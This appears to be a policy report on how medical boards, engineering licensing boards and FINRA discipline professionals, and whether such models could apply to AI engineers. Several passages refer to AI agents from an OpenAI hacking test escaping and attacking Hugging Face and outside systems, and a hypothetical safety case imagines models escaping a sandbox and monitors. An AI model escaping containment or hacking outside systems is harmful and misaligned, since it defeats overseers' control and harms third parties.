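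State medical boards discipline doctors at very different rates. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 licensees, while neighboring Indiana's took 0.17. Doctors' conduct can't plausibly differ 11-fold between the two states, so the figures mostly measure how boards behave. The main Pennsylvania board, which has almost 56,000 licensees, reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. The board almost certainly either sent its 2023 reports late or failed to restrict at least one doctor it had reason to restrict.

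The national fall may have several causes. The pandemic disrupted the boards' work, and discipline over drugs and alcohol had already been declining. *Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use* found that such actions fell from 5.6 per 10,000 doctors in 2004 to 1.6 in 2020. A falling count alone can't show whether doctors have improved, more are being treated privately or boards have become less active.

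### Do boards punish negligence?

Researchers in the early 1990s found that most discipline of doctors didn't directly concern clinical competence. Medical boards had a reputation for pursuing drug offenses, sexual misconduct and fraud while ignoring poor care.

More recent figures look different. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* covers 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, in which boards cited 6,655 offenses.

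| Offense | Share of all offenses |
|---|---|
| Negligence | 28.7% |
| Poor record-keeping | 14.9% |
| Inappropriate prescribing | 13.5% |
| Crime | 9.0% |
| Alcohol or drug abuse | 4.8% |
| Inappropriate relations with patients | 3.0% |

Most of the rest fell into a catch-all category. One case can involve several offenses, so these figures are not shares of doctors. Negligence appeared in at most 61% of the proceedings, and in fewer if boards sometimes cited it more than once against the same doctor. Quality of care was also the leading cause of adverse actions in North Carolina in 2025. At one meeting that December, the Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 13 doctors, four over the standard of care and one over impairment.

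Medical boards punish negligence, and in the largest states they cite it more often than any other ground for discipline, but they punish only a small fraction of the negligence that occurs.

### Leniency and the difficulty of proof

Allensworth and Gallagher read the decisions of Tennessee's medical board from 2016 to 2020. The board took away the doctor's license, at least temporarily, in only 33% of cases involving sexual misconduct. Almost two thirds of the doctors it found to have prescribed improperly stayed in practice, during an opioid crisis. Allensworth and Gallagher blame the way boards work. Most members are practicing doctors who judge their colleagues a few days a quarter, with little pay, training or written guidance. At a 2019 hearing, a panel gave a license back to a doctor with two convictions for dealing in prescription drugs. The member who led the discussion thought the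 doctor had "a good heart". He was on his second day as a member and had had a two-hour orientation.

Boards also often fail to act on hospitals' findings. Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them* found that, of 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or removed their right to treat patients there, 55% had faced no action from any state board.

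The usual reply is that negligence is hard to prove. A patient can do badly under excellent care, so the board needs experts to say what a competent doctor would have done, and the accused doctor can hire others to disagree. Board members have told researchers that they struggle to decide how many negligent acts amount to incompetence. Most boards depend on license fees, which their doctor members have an interest in keeping low, so a long hearing can strain the budget.

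This reply explains why few negligence cases begin, but not why the Tennessee board imposed a light sanction after it had already found the facts. It also doesn't fully excuse boards' inaction after a hospital's doctors have reviewed a colleague's work and restricted it, though some boards may have sent private letters in those cases.

Britain once had much the same system. Its General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors, also judged them, and doctors ran it. Then it emerged that Harold Shipman, a family doctor, had murdered hundreds of patients. An inquiry concluded that the GMC had consistently put fairness to doctors above protecting patients. The GMC still sets the rules, but half of its governing body are now laypeople, and a separate tribunal decides the cases. The tribunal's doctors, lawyers and laypeople are trained and paid, and they have detailed guidance on sanctions.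 In two years of British decisions, Allensworth and Gallagher found harsher outcomes for serious misconduct than in Tennessee. The two health systems differ too much for a reliable comparison, and harsher sanctions don't prove that patients are safer. But the reform shows that a profession can supply expertise without controlling the decisions.

### Few doctors, many payments

Boards with little money could concentrate on the doctors most likely to do harm. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) covers 66,426 malpractice claims paid on behalf of 54,099 US doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the payments.

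If all of the roughly 870,000 doctors implied by the figures had run the same risk, about 2,400 would have had two or more payments by chance. The actual number was about 8,700. Some of the difference comes from the type of work, since the risk of a further payment was four times as high for neurosurgeons as for psychiatrists. But after Studdert and colleagues adjusted for such differences, a doctor with three payments was still three times as likely to have another as a doctor with one.

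A doctor with three malpractice payments had a 24% chance of another within two years. If a board had revoked the licenses of all 2,160 such doctors, about three-quarters of those removed would have had no further payment in that time. Insurers also settle some claims without any finding of negligence. Payments are therefore a poor basis for punishment but a good way to choose whom to inspect. Even a doctor with ten payments has only a 33% chance of ever facing discipline, which suggests that boards make little use of payment records.

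### Repeat offenders

Grant and Alfred (2007) found that about 20% of the doctors who received severe sanctions from state boards were repeat offenders. Boards also varied widely in how severely they treated similar violations, according to the summary in California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*. Grant and Alfred recommended rehabilitation for doctors whose conduct could improve and revocation for those who kept offending, an approach close to the enforcement pyramid.

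*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) followed 975 clinicians whom Washington State disciplined between 2008 and 2020, and found that only 6.8% were disciplined again. This figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it is the share of all disciplined clinicians who reoffended, not the share of severe cases that involved a repeat offender, and because those disciplined in 2019 had little time to reoffend. The repeat offenders had drawn an average of 3.2 complaints before their first sanction, which came 7.3 years after a complaint. Almost half of the later sanctions were for disobeying an earlier order. Disobedience is much easier to prove than negligence, which is a good reason to impose conditions after a first lapse even if they don't reform anyone.

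None of this shows whether discipline makes doctors safer, because disciplined doctors were probably riskier to begin with and boards watch them more closely afterward. Some training may help. The editorial *Addressing Recidivism* (2022) reports that in a review of more than 2,000 sets of patient charts, substandard care continued less often among doctors who had completed an assessment and a course before a monitor began checking their work. However, doctors who take a course first may also be more willing to improve.

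### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Each state issues its own licenses, so a doctor who lost one could once move to another state without disclosing the loss. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in response, and it has collected reports since September 1990. State boards must report the sanctions they impose, hospitals must report certain restrictions on their doctors, and insurers must report every malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf.

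Suppose Ohio suspends a surgeon who then applies for a job at a hospital in Indiana. The hospital must look the surgeon up in the data bank before making the appointment, so it will find the suspension even if the application doesn't mention it. It must also check its whole medical staff again at least every two years. The Indiana board can search the data bank too, but federal rules don't require it to. Patients can't, because Congress closed the data bank to the public, but they can usually find public sanctions on a state board's website.

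The data bank may well have stopped doctors from moving to escape their records. In a later study of 480,894 doctors, Studdert and colleagues found that those with several malpractice payments were no more likely to relocate than other doctors (Stanford FSI's *Physicians with multiple malpractice claims are more likely to stop practicing*). Studdert told The Hospitalist that the data bank probably contributed to this, but nobody can be sure without figures from before 1990.

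Many of these doctors went into solo practice instead. Those with five or more payments had nearly 150% higher odds of doing so than doctors with none. A doctor who works alone and needs no hospital post has no employer to check their record. In Washington State, 53% of repeat offenders worked alone, compared with 7% of all clinicians.

The data bank also depends on people reporting to it. Some hospitals let a dangerous doctor resign quietly so that they have nothing to report. Three Dallas hospitals learned about a neurosurgeon who maimed or killed dozens of patients within 14 months, and each asked him to leave. Someone also has to read the records. The Tennessee panel that saw a good heart in a doctor never heard that North Carolina had disciplined the doctor, although that state's records were public and easy to search.

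### How the license reaches AI

A medical board can discipline a doctor who misuses AI without any new law. In April 2024, delegates from the boards adopted FSMB's guidance on AI in clinical practice. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* holds doctors responsible for how they use AI and, as quoted by Law360, says that "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI is a violation" of professional duties. A legal commentary on JD Supra notes that the guidance is nonbinding, but the boards that approved it would hear any disciplinary case.

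Public examples of discipline are still rare. In November 2026, a disciplinary tribunal in Amsterdam gave a doctor a warning, its mildest sanction, for careless use of AI. Van den Elsen (2026), in *Arts krijgt waarschuwing van tuchtcollege voor onzorgvuldig AI-gebruik*, reports that the doctor had written medical opinions in 2024 for a company that handles personal injury claims. She used OpenAI's technology to turn notes into prose, explain medical terms and sometimes combine summaries into a first draft of a patient's history. She admitted she hadn't always checked the results properly. The tribunal examined ten files and found repeated factual errors, careless accounts of medical documents and poorly supported conclusions. It also found that she had breached medical confidentiality by entering patient information into the AI tool.

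The company itself had brought the complaint. The tribunal said that the company had supervised her too little, knowing that she had only four months' experience as a medical adviser, but that she was still responsible. It sanctioned only her. The company is also suing her for €380,000, which is likely to worry her far more than the warning.

Like the courts that fined lawyers over invented citations, the tribunal didn't need to know why the AI had made mistakes. It compared the opinions with the medical records and asked whether a competent doctor would have signed them. The same test would work for a doctor who accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis, but it becomes harder to apply as the systems improve. If an AI system is right more often than most specialists, a doctor who overrules it may have more to explain than one who follows it, and "human judgment" gives little guidance on which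 to choose.

Medical boards discipline doctors through their licenses, so they can't discipline anyone for a decision that no doctor made. Utah was the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and its medical board wants the trial halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). If the chatbot renews the wrong drug, the board can't trace the renewal to a doctor's signature and has no license to suspend. The American Medical Association says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot hold a medical license. That protects the meaning of the license, but someone other than the board must then have the power to sanction the company that runs the chatbot.

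### What AI developers lack

A doctor's mistake usually harms a patient who knows the doctor's name and has a chart that an investigator can read. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company didn't know whose they were. A developer also makes one model for millions of users, so a careless test may harm nobody for months and then harm many people who have never dealt with the company.

Doctors also share a standard of care. When a board wants to know whether a cardiologist was careless, it can ask another cardiologist who has treated hundreds of similar patients. Only a handful of companies have run hacking tests on frontier models, and most people who know how to run them work for the accused developer or its rivals. An AI tribunal would have even more trouble than a medical board finding qualified, neutral experts. The British arrangement would help, because specialists explain the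 evidence but others cast most of the votes.

A state can stop a doctor from working because it keeps a register of who is allowed to practice, but anyone may train a model without a license. If a lab dismisses an engineer for ignoring an alarm, the engineer can start at another lab the next week without either lab telling anyone.

The data bank's reporting rules would be easier to copy than the license. Hospitals and insurers supply much of the data bank's information, while California's AI law relies mainly on developers to report themselves. A legislature could require insurers to report payments for harm caused by AI agents, and hospitals and banks to report when they stop using a system for safety reasons. Buyers could then check a supplier's record before signing a contract. These records would be most useful for checking the many small companies that sell AI tools, since the largest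 developers' failures are already widely known.

A similar record of individual engineers would be riskier, because a lab and an engineer may disagree about why the engineer was fired, as OpenAI and three of its former employees do. If a lab could enter its own version in a database that every other lab had to consult, it could end a critic's career. A doctor who may lose a license can at least demand a hearing before the board and appeal to a court.

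## Licensing in engineering and the short-lived exam for software engineers

An American engineer who designs a public bridge needs a license, but one who designs cars, pacemakers or AI models for a manufacturer usually doesn't. In 1998 Texas began trying to bring software engineers into the licensing system. A national exam followed in 2013, but very few people took it.

### The seal

Every state licenses professional engineers, or PEs. The usual route is an accredited degree, an exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of experience, a second exam on engineering practice, and references from existing PEs. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state boards, sets the exams. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) counts 29,838 examinees for the practice exam in the year to September 2025.

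People usually need the license if they sell engineering services directly to the public or approve designs that a state agency must check. A large team can work on such a design, but only the person who authorizes it needs a license, according to Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* In most states the license doesn't name a specialty. Engineers must judge their own competence, and a board can fine them or take away their license if they work outside it.

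Professional engineers (PEs) put a personal seal on their plans. In Missouri, the seal is legally equivalent to a signature and makes the engineer responsible for the whole project, except for any documents the engineer disclaims in writing. An engineer who seals plans prepared without their personal supervision commits a misdemeanor.

That last rule stops engineers from renting out their signatures. The engineer must be in "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), says the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that checking finished drawings isn't enough.

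### The industrial exemption

Most engineers never need a seal. In 2001, about 40% of civil engineers had a license, but only 10% of electrical engineers did, largely because the industrial exemption lets a company's employees work on its own products without a license. NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* finds some kind of exemption in 53 US states and territories.

The Texas Engineering Practice Act exempts employees from licensing if they research, develop, design or produce their company's products, expressly including software. An AI developer in Texas can therefore train a model without employing any licensed engineers.

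Golden (2017), in *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions*, recounts that some people regard the exemption as a concession to industry that was needed to pass the first licensing laws. A better argument for it is that a manufacturer, unlike a homeowner, can tell a good engineer from a bad one, and has to answer for its products anyway. But a manufacturer may know exactly how good its engineers are and still overrule them to meet a deadline. NSPE, in *Licensure Exemptions* (2023), wants someone in every chain of decisions to have a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations. NCEES has amended its model law to require a licensed engineer in charge of designing products and systems that can affect public safety, but the change has no force until states adopt it, as EJCDC (2014), a committee that drafts standard engineering contracts, pointed out.

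Regulators can also require a license for one dangerous step and leave the rest of the exemption alone. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department required a PE to certify certain changes to the casing and cement of offshore wells. The Texas engineering board can require a PE to design and seal particular products if that is necessary for public safety. Since the law counts software as a product, the board could perhaps require a seal on an AI model without new legislation. But this power covers only products "delivered to or used by the public", so it probably wouldn't apply to a hacking test inside a lab.

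### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of July 17, 1981, two walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The walkways, on the second and fourth floors, hung one directly above the other over a lobby holding between 1,500 and 2,000 people.

In the original design, six long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this design awkward to make and proposed two sets of rods instead, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the ceiling and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

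The change doubled the load on the joints between the rods and the fourth-floor walkway, although the ceiling carried the same weight either way. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries no more than before, but the upper person's hands must now hold two people. Even as first designed, the joints had only 60% of the strength that the city's building code required, and as built they had 31%.

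The Missouri Court of Appeals' decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the structural engineers missed this. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the project, said he had expected Havens to design the joints. His drawings made the joints look finished, so Havens assumed he had designed them. When a technician asked about the second set of rods, Duncan replied that the idea was "basically the same". He also assured an architect that the new design was safe, apparently without doing the necessary calculations. He said he had done one, but his firm's files contained no record of it.

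During construction, part of the atrium roof collapsed. The owner paid the engineers an extra fee to check all the steel in the atrium. They reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof.

Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984, more than two and a half years after the walkways fell. A state commission held 27 days of hearings and found gross negligence. Nobody was convicted of a crime, but the board revoked the certificates of Duncan, his superior Jack Gillum (whose seal was on the drawings), and their firm, G.C.E. The appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988, though it threw out one finding against Gillum because the board hadn't charged him with it.

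The commission defined gross negligence as conduct that "demonstrates a conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court saw no substantial difference between this and Missouri's criminal definition of recklessness. Duncan lost his license over a series of lapses, from the first drawings to the false report on the steel. A single careless slip wouldn't have been enough, because Missouri's engineering statute doesn't punish ordinary negligence.

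### How the seal settled who was responsible

Gillum argued that he couldn't be held responsible for the final shop drawings because Havens' staff had prepared them and he had no authority over that staff. The argument is reasonable, and any of the parties behind a misbehaving AI agent could make a similar one.

The argument failed because Gillum had sealed the structural drawings without disclaiming responsibility for anything, which by law made him responsible for the whole engineering project, including drawings that others made later. This rule mattered more because the industrial exemption covered the fabricator's employees, so the board couldn't discipline them. Gillum and Duncan also said that engineers customarily left such joints to the fabricator, but the court called custom irrelevant because it conflicted with the statute.

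Gillum's seal allowed the board to charge him before anyone had worked out who had said what to whom, though it didn't prove that he was the most to blame. He had accepted that liability in return for the right to practice. At OpenAI, by contrast, nobody had signed for the whole test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The court also said that the engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because their lapse was approving an unsafe design. A board can therefore punish a near miss, but only if someone notices it. A third walkway in the same lobby did not fall but had a high probability of failing during the building's life. The board added it to the charges only during the hearing.

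### Texas and the software exam

In June 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. It did so partly because many programmers already had "engineer" on their business cards, a title that only a licensed professional engineer may use freely in Texas. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999) reports that the state board worried its rules would become a hardship for them. No exam existed yet, so applicants needed at least 16 years of experience, or 12 with an accredited engineering degree. They also needed nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

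Texas asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help prepare an exam. The ACM refused to support licensing. Its council called the idea premature in May 1999, and a year later the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely tied to the Texas request. In its account in Communications of the ACM, it objected that candidates would have to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. It also feared that the public would take a license as a promise of reliable software, which nobody then knew how to guarantee.

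An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two specialists in software safety, also unanimously opposed licensing. They thought the exemption would excuse virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software. Engineers hadn't agreed on what people writing such software need to know, and a typical exam took three years to update and would be out of date by then. Lawsuits from failed candidates had also led the examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, which don't test well whether someone can design a safe system.

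Supporters pointed to systems that software already ran, such as power grids and emergency dispatch. NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE bodies formed a consortium to promote an exam, and ten state boards wrote letters in favor. NSPE also cited a survey in which nearly 63% of software engineers agreed that they should be licensed if their work affected public health, safety or welfare.

NCEES first held the exam in 2013, and 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time takers in two consecutive sittings. In April 2017 the software exam had 15, while the chemical engineering exam had 317, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES decided in February 2018 to drop the exam and held it for the last time in April 2019.

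Its director of exam services, Tim Miller, gave two explanations. Few software graduates took the fundamentals exam that comes first, and boards weren't regulating software engineers, so there was little reason to go further. The survey is consistent with this, because people can agree that dangerous work should require a license and still be unwilling to study thermodynamics for one their employer doesn't ask for. Few software engineers sought a credential in Britain either, although it had no such exam. By 1999 they had been able to become chartered for almost a decade, but in a note published with Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge wrote that only a small minority did, probably because employers didn't ask for it.

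Four years after Texas began licensing software engineers, *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, a Communications of the ACM article by two professors, reported that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked the professors about it, and the only change they reported at Rice was that their software engineering course was now called "software construction".

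The closest exam still open to a software engineer who wants a license is the one in computer engineering. It had 26 examinees in 2024–25, fewer than one in a thousand of all examinees. These numbers suggest that a voluntary license for AI engineers would attract very few people. Because the license was optional for almost everyone, they don't show whether a compulsory one would make software safer.

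### Should AI engineers need a license?

Courts in the United States have almost always refused to hold software developers to the professional standards of doctors or lawyers, as Tobey, in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, notes. Part of the reason is that developers have no license. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, would decide the question differently. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, treats an occupation as a profession if it meets three tests:

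- The work depends on judgment because the field is an inexact art.
- Those judgments carry a high risk of bad outcomes.
- Society can't do without the service.

Choi had earlier concluded that software developers pass all three. The people who build AI models clearly pass the second, but Choi doubted that they pass the other two, because society in 2024 could still manage without AI and because modern techniques might let experts agree on uniform standards, which would leave less room for judgment. For the time being, Choi preferred strict liability, under which developers are liable even if they took care. The first reason is already weaker, since hospitals, banks and offices now depend on these models.

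Sharma (2025), a law professor, starts from the same lack of agreed standards but reaches the opposite conclusion. Sharma argues that doctors were licensed before medical knowledge was perfect, and that a profession can write the standards AI lacks. Sharma proposes a federal board that would license anyone who builds commercial AI products, set technical and ethical rules, and suspend or expel engineers who break them. An engineer told to rush a product could then refuse because she might lose her license if she obeyed. The rules could also require engineers to document their decisions, which would make failures easier to trace.

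Sharma admits that medical boards are slow and often too lenient with members of their own profession. The proposed remedies are good funding, equal numbers of board members from inside and outside the profession, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the FTC. These would help reduce leniency but would not ease the shortage of neutral experts on frontier models.

Some of the ACM's old objections would matter little for a new federal license. The board wouldn't have to ask about fluid mechanics, and Congress could leave out the industrial exemption. But if a three-year exam cycle was too slow for software in 2002, it would be far too slow for AI. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the organization's president, Elizabeth Beckett, imagines a system designed from scratch that would rely less on exams and use portfolios of real work, peer assessment and regular checks that engineers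 are keeping their skills current. Beckett is open to new kinds of license where the public is at risk and names cybersecurity as a field that fits the present system badly, but doesn't propose a license for AI engineers.

A bigger problem is deciding who needs the license. Sharma would leave research labs out and let the board decide whether testing a model counts as AI engineering. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so a board that excluded testing would have had no authority over the people who ran that test. Requiring a license for everyone who cleans data or writes code for a model would cover thousands of people whose decisions rarely endanger anyone. The construction industry avoids this by requiring a license only for the person who approves the design.

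### People, firms or models

The US Senate's 2023 debate was mostly about licensing companies and their models. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Neither plan would have required engineers to be licensed, and Congress enacted neither.

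| What the license covers | What losing it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person | That engineer's right to sign or supervise | The employer can look for a more obliging engineer |
| A firm | All the licensed work of the company | A regulator may not dare to stop a large developer |
| A model | The release or use of one product | Dangerous tests can take place before anyone applies |

Sharma argues against licensing firms or models because it would concentrate talent in the largest companies, whereas a licensed engineer could leave and start a rival. This argument may hold for small AI products, but it's less convincing for frontier models, because the engineer would still have to pay for the computing power.

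Missouri registered both G.C.E. and its engineers, so it could punish both. After the Hyatt collapse, it revoked the certificates of Duncan, Gillum and the firm. If it had punished only one or the other, the firm could have hired new engineers, or Duncan and Gillum could have set up a new firm.

### A signature on a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A law could forbid a developer from running a hacking test on a frontier model, or releasing the model, until a licensed engineer has sealed a safety case for it. Under such a law, a developer might appoint an engineer named Kim. In her safety case for the next hacking test, Kim claims that the sandbox will hold, that monitors will detect an escape within ten minutes, and that the on-call staff will then stop the test.

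If the rules on responsible charge applied, Kim would have to help design the test and supervise the people who set up the monitors, not just read the document the night before and stamp it. She could disclaim responsibility for some parts, such as the training data, but the safety case would be worthless if she disclaimed the monitors. The law would therefore have to say which parts she may not disclaim.

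The models escape anyway. The board knows whom to charge but needs a standard to judge her by. Two cases are easy to judge. If Kim never checked whether the monitors were on, she showed the same indifference as Duncan and should lose her license. If she checked everything and the models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about, she made an honest error at most.

The hard case is one in which Kim had the sandbox tested for two days, but two weeks of testing would have exposed the flaw. Under the customary standard that courts apply to doctors, Kim would be judged by what others in her field do. There are only a few frontier labs, and if they all test for two days, she meets that standard. Under ordinary negligence, a court could decide that two days was careless even if every lab did the same, as in the tugboat case. The Missouri court added that the care an engineer owes grows with the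 harm the design could do, which would count against Kim if the model was very good at hacking.

The Hyatt case was easier because there was a building code. Anyone could see that the joints had only 31% of the strength it required, and the court said it didn't need experts to testify about good practice. No code specifies how long a sandbox must withstand attack or how quickly a monitor must raise the alarm. Until one does, a board could more easily justify disciplining Kim for skipping a step she had promised, or for keeping no record of it, than for misjudging a risk.

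Strict liability would be better placed on Kim's employer than on Kim. No sensible engineer would sign if an unforeseeable flaw could end her career, and Kim couldn't pay for a large accident anyway. Sharma expects malpractice insurance to develop, but insurers would have little experience on which to base premiums.

The law should also give Kim the power to stop the test. Gillum's complaint that he had no authority over the fabricator's staff failed in court, but it would be more justified coming from an engineer at an AI lab if managers could restart a test without her. The law should also require the company to tell the regulator whenever a signatory refuses to sign or is replaced. Otherwise the developer could dismiss Kim and keep asking other engineers until one agreed to sign.

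The developer might instead move the work abroad. Within the United States, an engineer disciplined in one state can also be disciplined in another. The Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) accepted the surrender of Gillum's registration and barred him from reapplying without its approval. It could do this because he was registered in Wisconsin. An American board would have no license to revoke if the person who ran the tests abroad had never held one.

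For products, the law could apply based on where a model is sold instead of where its engineers work. The Hyatt's architects had hired a Texas company, but the hotel stood in Missouri, so an engineer registered in Missouri had to seal the plans. Congress could likewise require a sealed safety case for every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. Tests run abroad are harder to regulate, because agents that escape from them can break into American computers before the developer has offered anything for sale. The US government could still fine a developer with American customers or assets, but a developer with neither could ignore the fine.

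## Discipline in the securities industry and proposals to copy it for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds, registers American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can bar them from the profession. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration all worked on versions of this system for AI, but so far they have only made plans and promises and have not penalized anyone.

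### A private regulator under a public one

FINRA is formally a Delaware nonprofit corporation (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but the law generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it, so membership works in practice as a license. A firm that FINRA expels must stop serving customers, and no member may employ anyone FINRA has barred. FINRA oversees roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, and the firms' fees fund it.

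The SEC can approve, change or veto FINRA's rules. It can also cancel or reduce a penalty on appeal, though it can't increase one. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress expanded the SEC's power over rules and discipline in 1975 because experience had exposed gaps in self-regulation. The SEC used the extra power in 1996, when it censured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for failing to police dealers who were coordinating prices on the Nasdaq stock market. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement.

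Suppose a broker named Lee trades constantly in a retired customer's account to earn a commission on each trade. The customer may complain, but FINRA also looks for misconduct without waiting for a complaint, which medical boards rarely do. It inspects every firm at least once every four years and the riskiest ones every year, and it uses computers to scan trading records for suspicious patterns. Its investigators can demand Lee's documents and testimony.

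Most cases end in a settlement. If Lee contests the charges, a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry hear the case. Lee can appeal to a second FINRA panel, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### Fines, suspensions and bars

FINRA publishes guidelines on the penalties its panels should consider. They recommend barring anyone who steals a customer's money, whatever the amount. A bar is also the standard penalty for someone who doesn't respond at all to investigators. Suspensions normally last up to two years, and a panel that thinks a broker deserves longer should consider a bar. The guidelines also recommend heavier penalties for repeat offenders and, where possible, taking away the offender's profit as well as imposing a fine. In Becker's model, taking away the profit alone would deter misconduct only if FINRA caught every offender.

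FINRA's rule requiring cooperation with investigators may be the one most worth copying for AI. It lets FINRA punish a refusal to hand over information without first proving any other lapse. By contrast, California's attorney general, who says OpenAI withheld details of some incidents, needs a judge to force the company to provide them.

In 2018 FINRA barred about 390 people, suspended about 470 and expelled 16 firms. In 2022 it barred about 230, suspended about 330 and expelled six. The 2022 bars and suspensions come to about 0.9 per 1,000 brokers, close to the rate of serious actions against doctors. As with doctors, the drop since 2018 could mean better conduct or weaker enforcement.

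Critics think FINRA is too soft on large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to pay for compliance. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but a consulting firm found that FINRA labeled none in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

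FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million in 2021, one of its largest fines, partly for letting software approve customers for options trading with little human oversight. The software approved thousands who didn't qualify. FINRA could punish this without an AI law because Robinhood already had a duty to supervise how it approved accounts. The fine equaled about 11 days of Robinhood's revenue that year, which lends some support to Bennett's complaint.

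### Managers who fail to supervise

The SEC can punish a manager who "failed reasonably to supervise" someone who broke securities law, even if the manager didn't take part in the violation or know about it. Managers have a defense if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, they carried out their duties under those procedures, and they had no reason to think anyone was ignoring the procedures. FINRA also has its own supervision rule.

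The best-known case involved Salomon Brothers, then one of the largest firms on Wall Street. In April 1991 its top executives learned that a trader, Paul Mozer, had submitted a false bid in an auction of US government bonds. The firm's chief lawyer told them the bid appeared to be a crime. They agreed that someone should tell the government but did nothing for months, and Mozer submitted more false bids.

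The SEC (1992) punished the executives individually:

| Executive | Fine | Other sanction |
|---|---|---|
| John Gutfreund, chairman and chief executive | $100,000 | Could never again run a brokerage |
| Thomas Strauss, president | $75,000 | Six-month suspension |
| John Meriwether, vice chairman | $50,000 | Three-month suspension |

The fines were trivial relative to Wall Street salaries, but Gutfreund lost the right to do his old job. The firm paid $290 million and stayed in business.

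Penalties for ordinary managers are usually milder. Before FINRA revised its guidelines in 2022, they recommended fining a manager $5,000 to $77,000 for failing to supervise and suggested suspending them from supervisory work for up to 30 business days. In egregious cases, a panel could suspend the manager from all work for up to two years or impose a bar.

The American AI laws have no such supervision rule. Under one, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would ask whether OpenAI had reasonable procedures for getting warnings to its leaders, and whether the leaders had followed those procedures. If the leaders really didn't know how much the agents' messaging mattered, that would excuse them only if the answer to both questions was yes. They would be in a worse position if they had known. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York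 Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

### Advisers who keep working

Anyone can look up a broker for free in FINRA's BrokerCheck database. It shows past jobs, customer complaints, settlements, penalties and some dismissals. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to file the reason. These records make it possible to track brokers after a lapse, which nobody can yet do for AI engineers.

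*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. Its definition of misconduct included settled customer complaints, penalties from regulators, and job losses over alleged wrongdoing. About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some large firms the share was above 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record had more than one offense.

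About 48% of advisers left their firm within a year of misconduct, compared with 19% of advisers in a normal year. Of those who left, 44% had joined another firm in the industry within a year. So of 100 advisers caught in misconduct, about 52 kept their jobs and 21 found new ones within a year, leaving nearly three-quarters still advising people.

Employers punished advisers for misconduct, but other firms undid much of the punishment by hiring them. Those firms tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff, and they paid less. Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms survive because some customers don't know that they should check an adviser's record, or how to do it. Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

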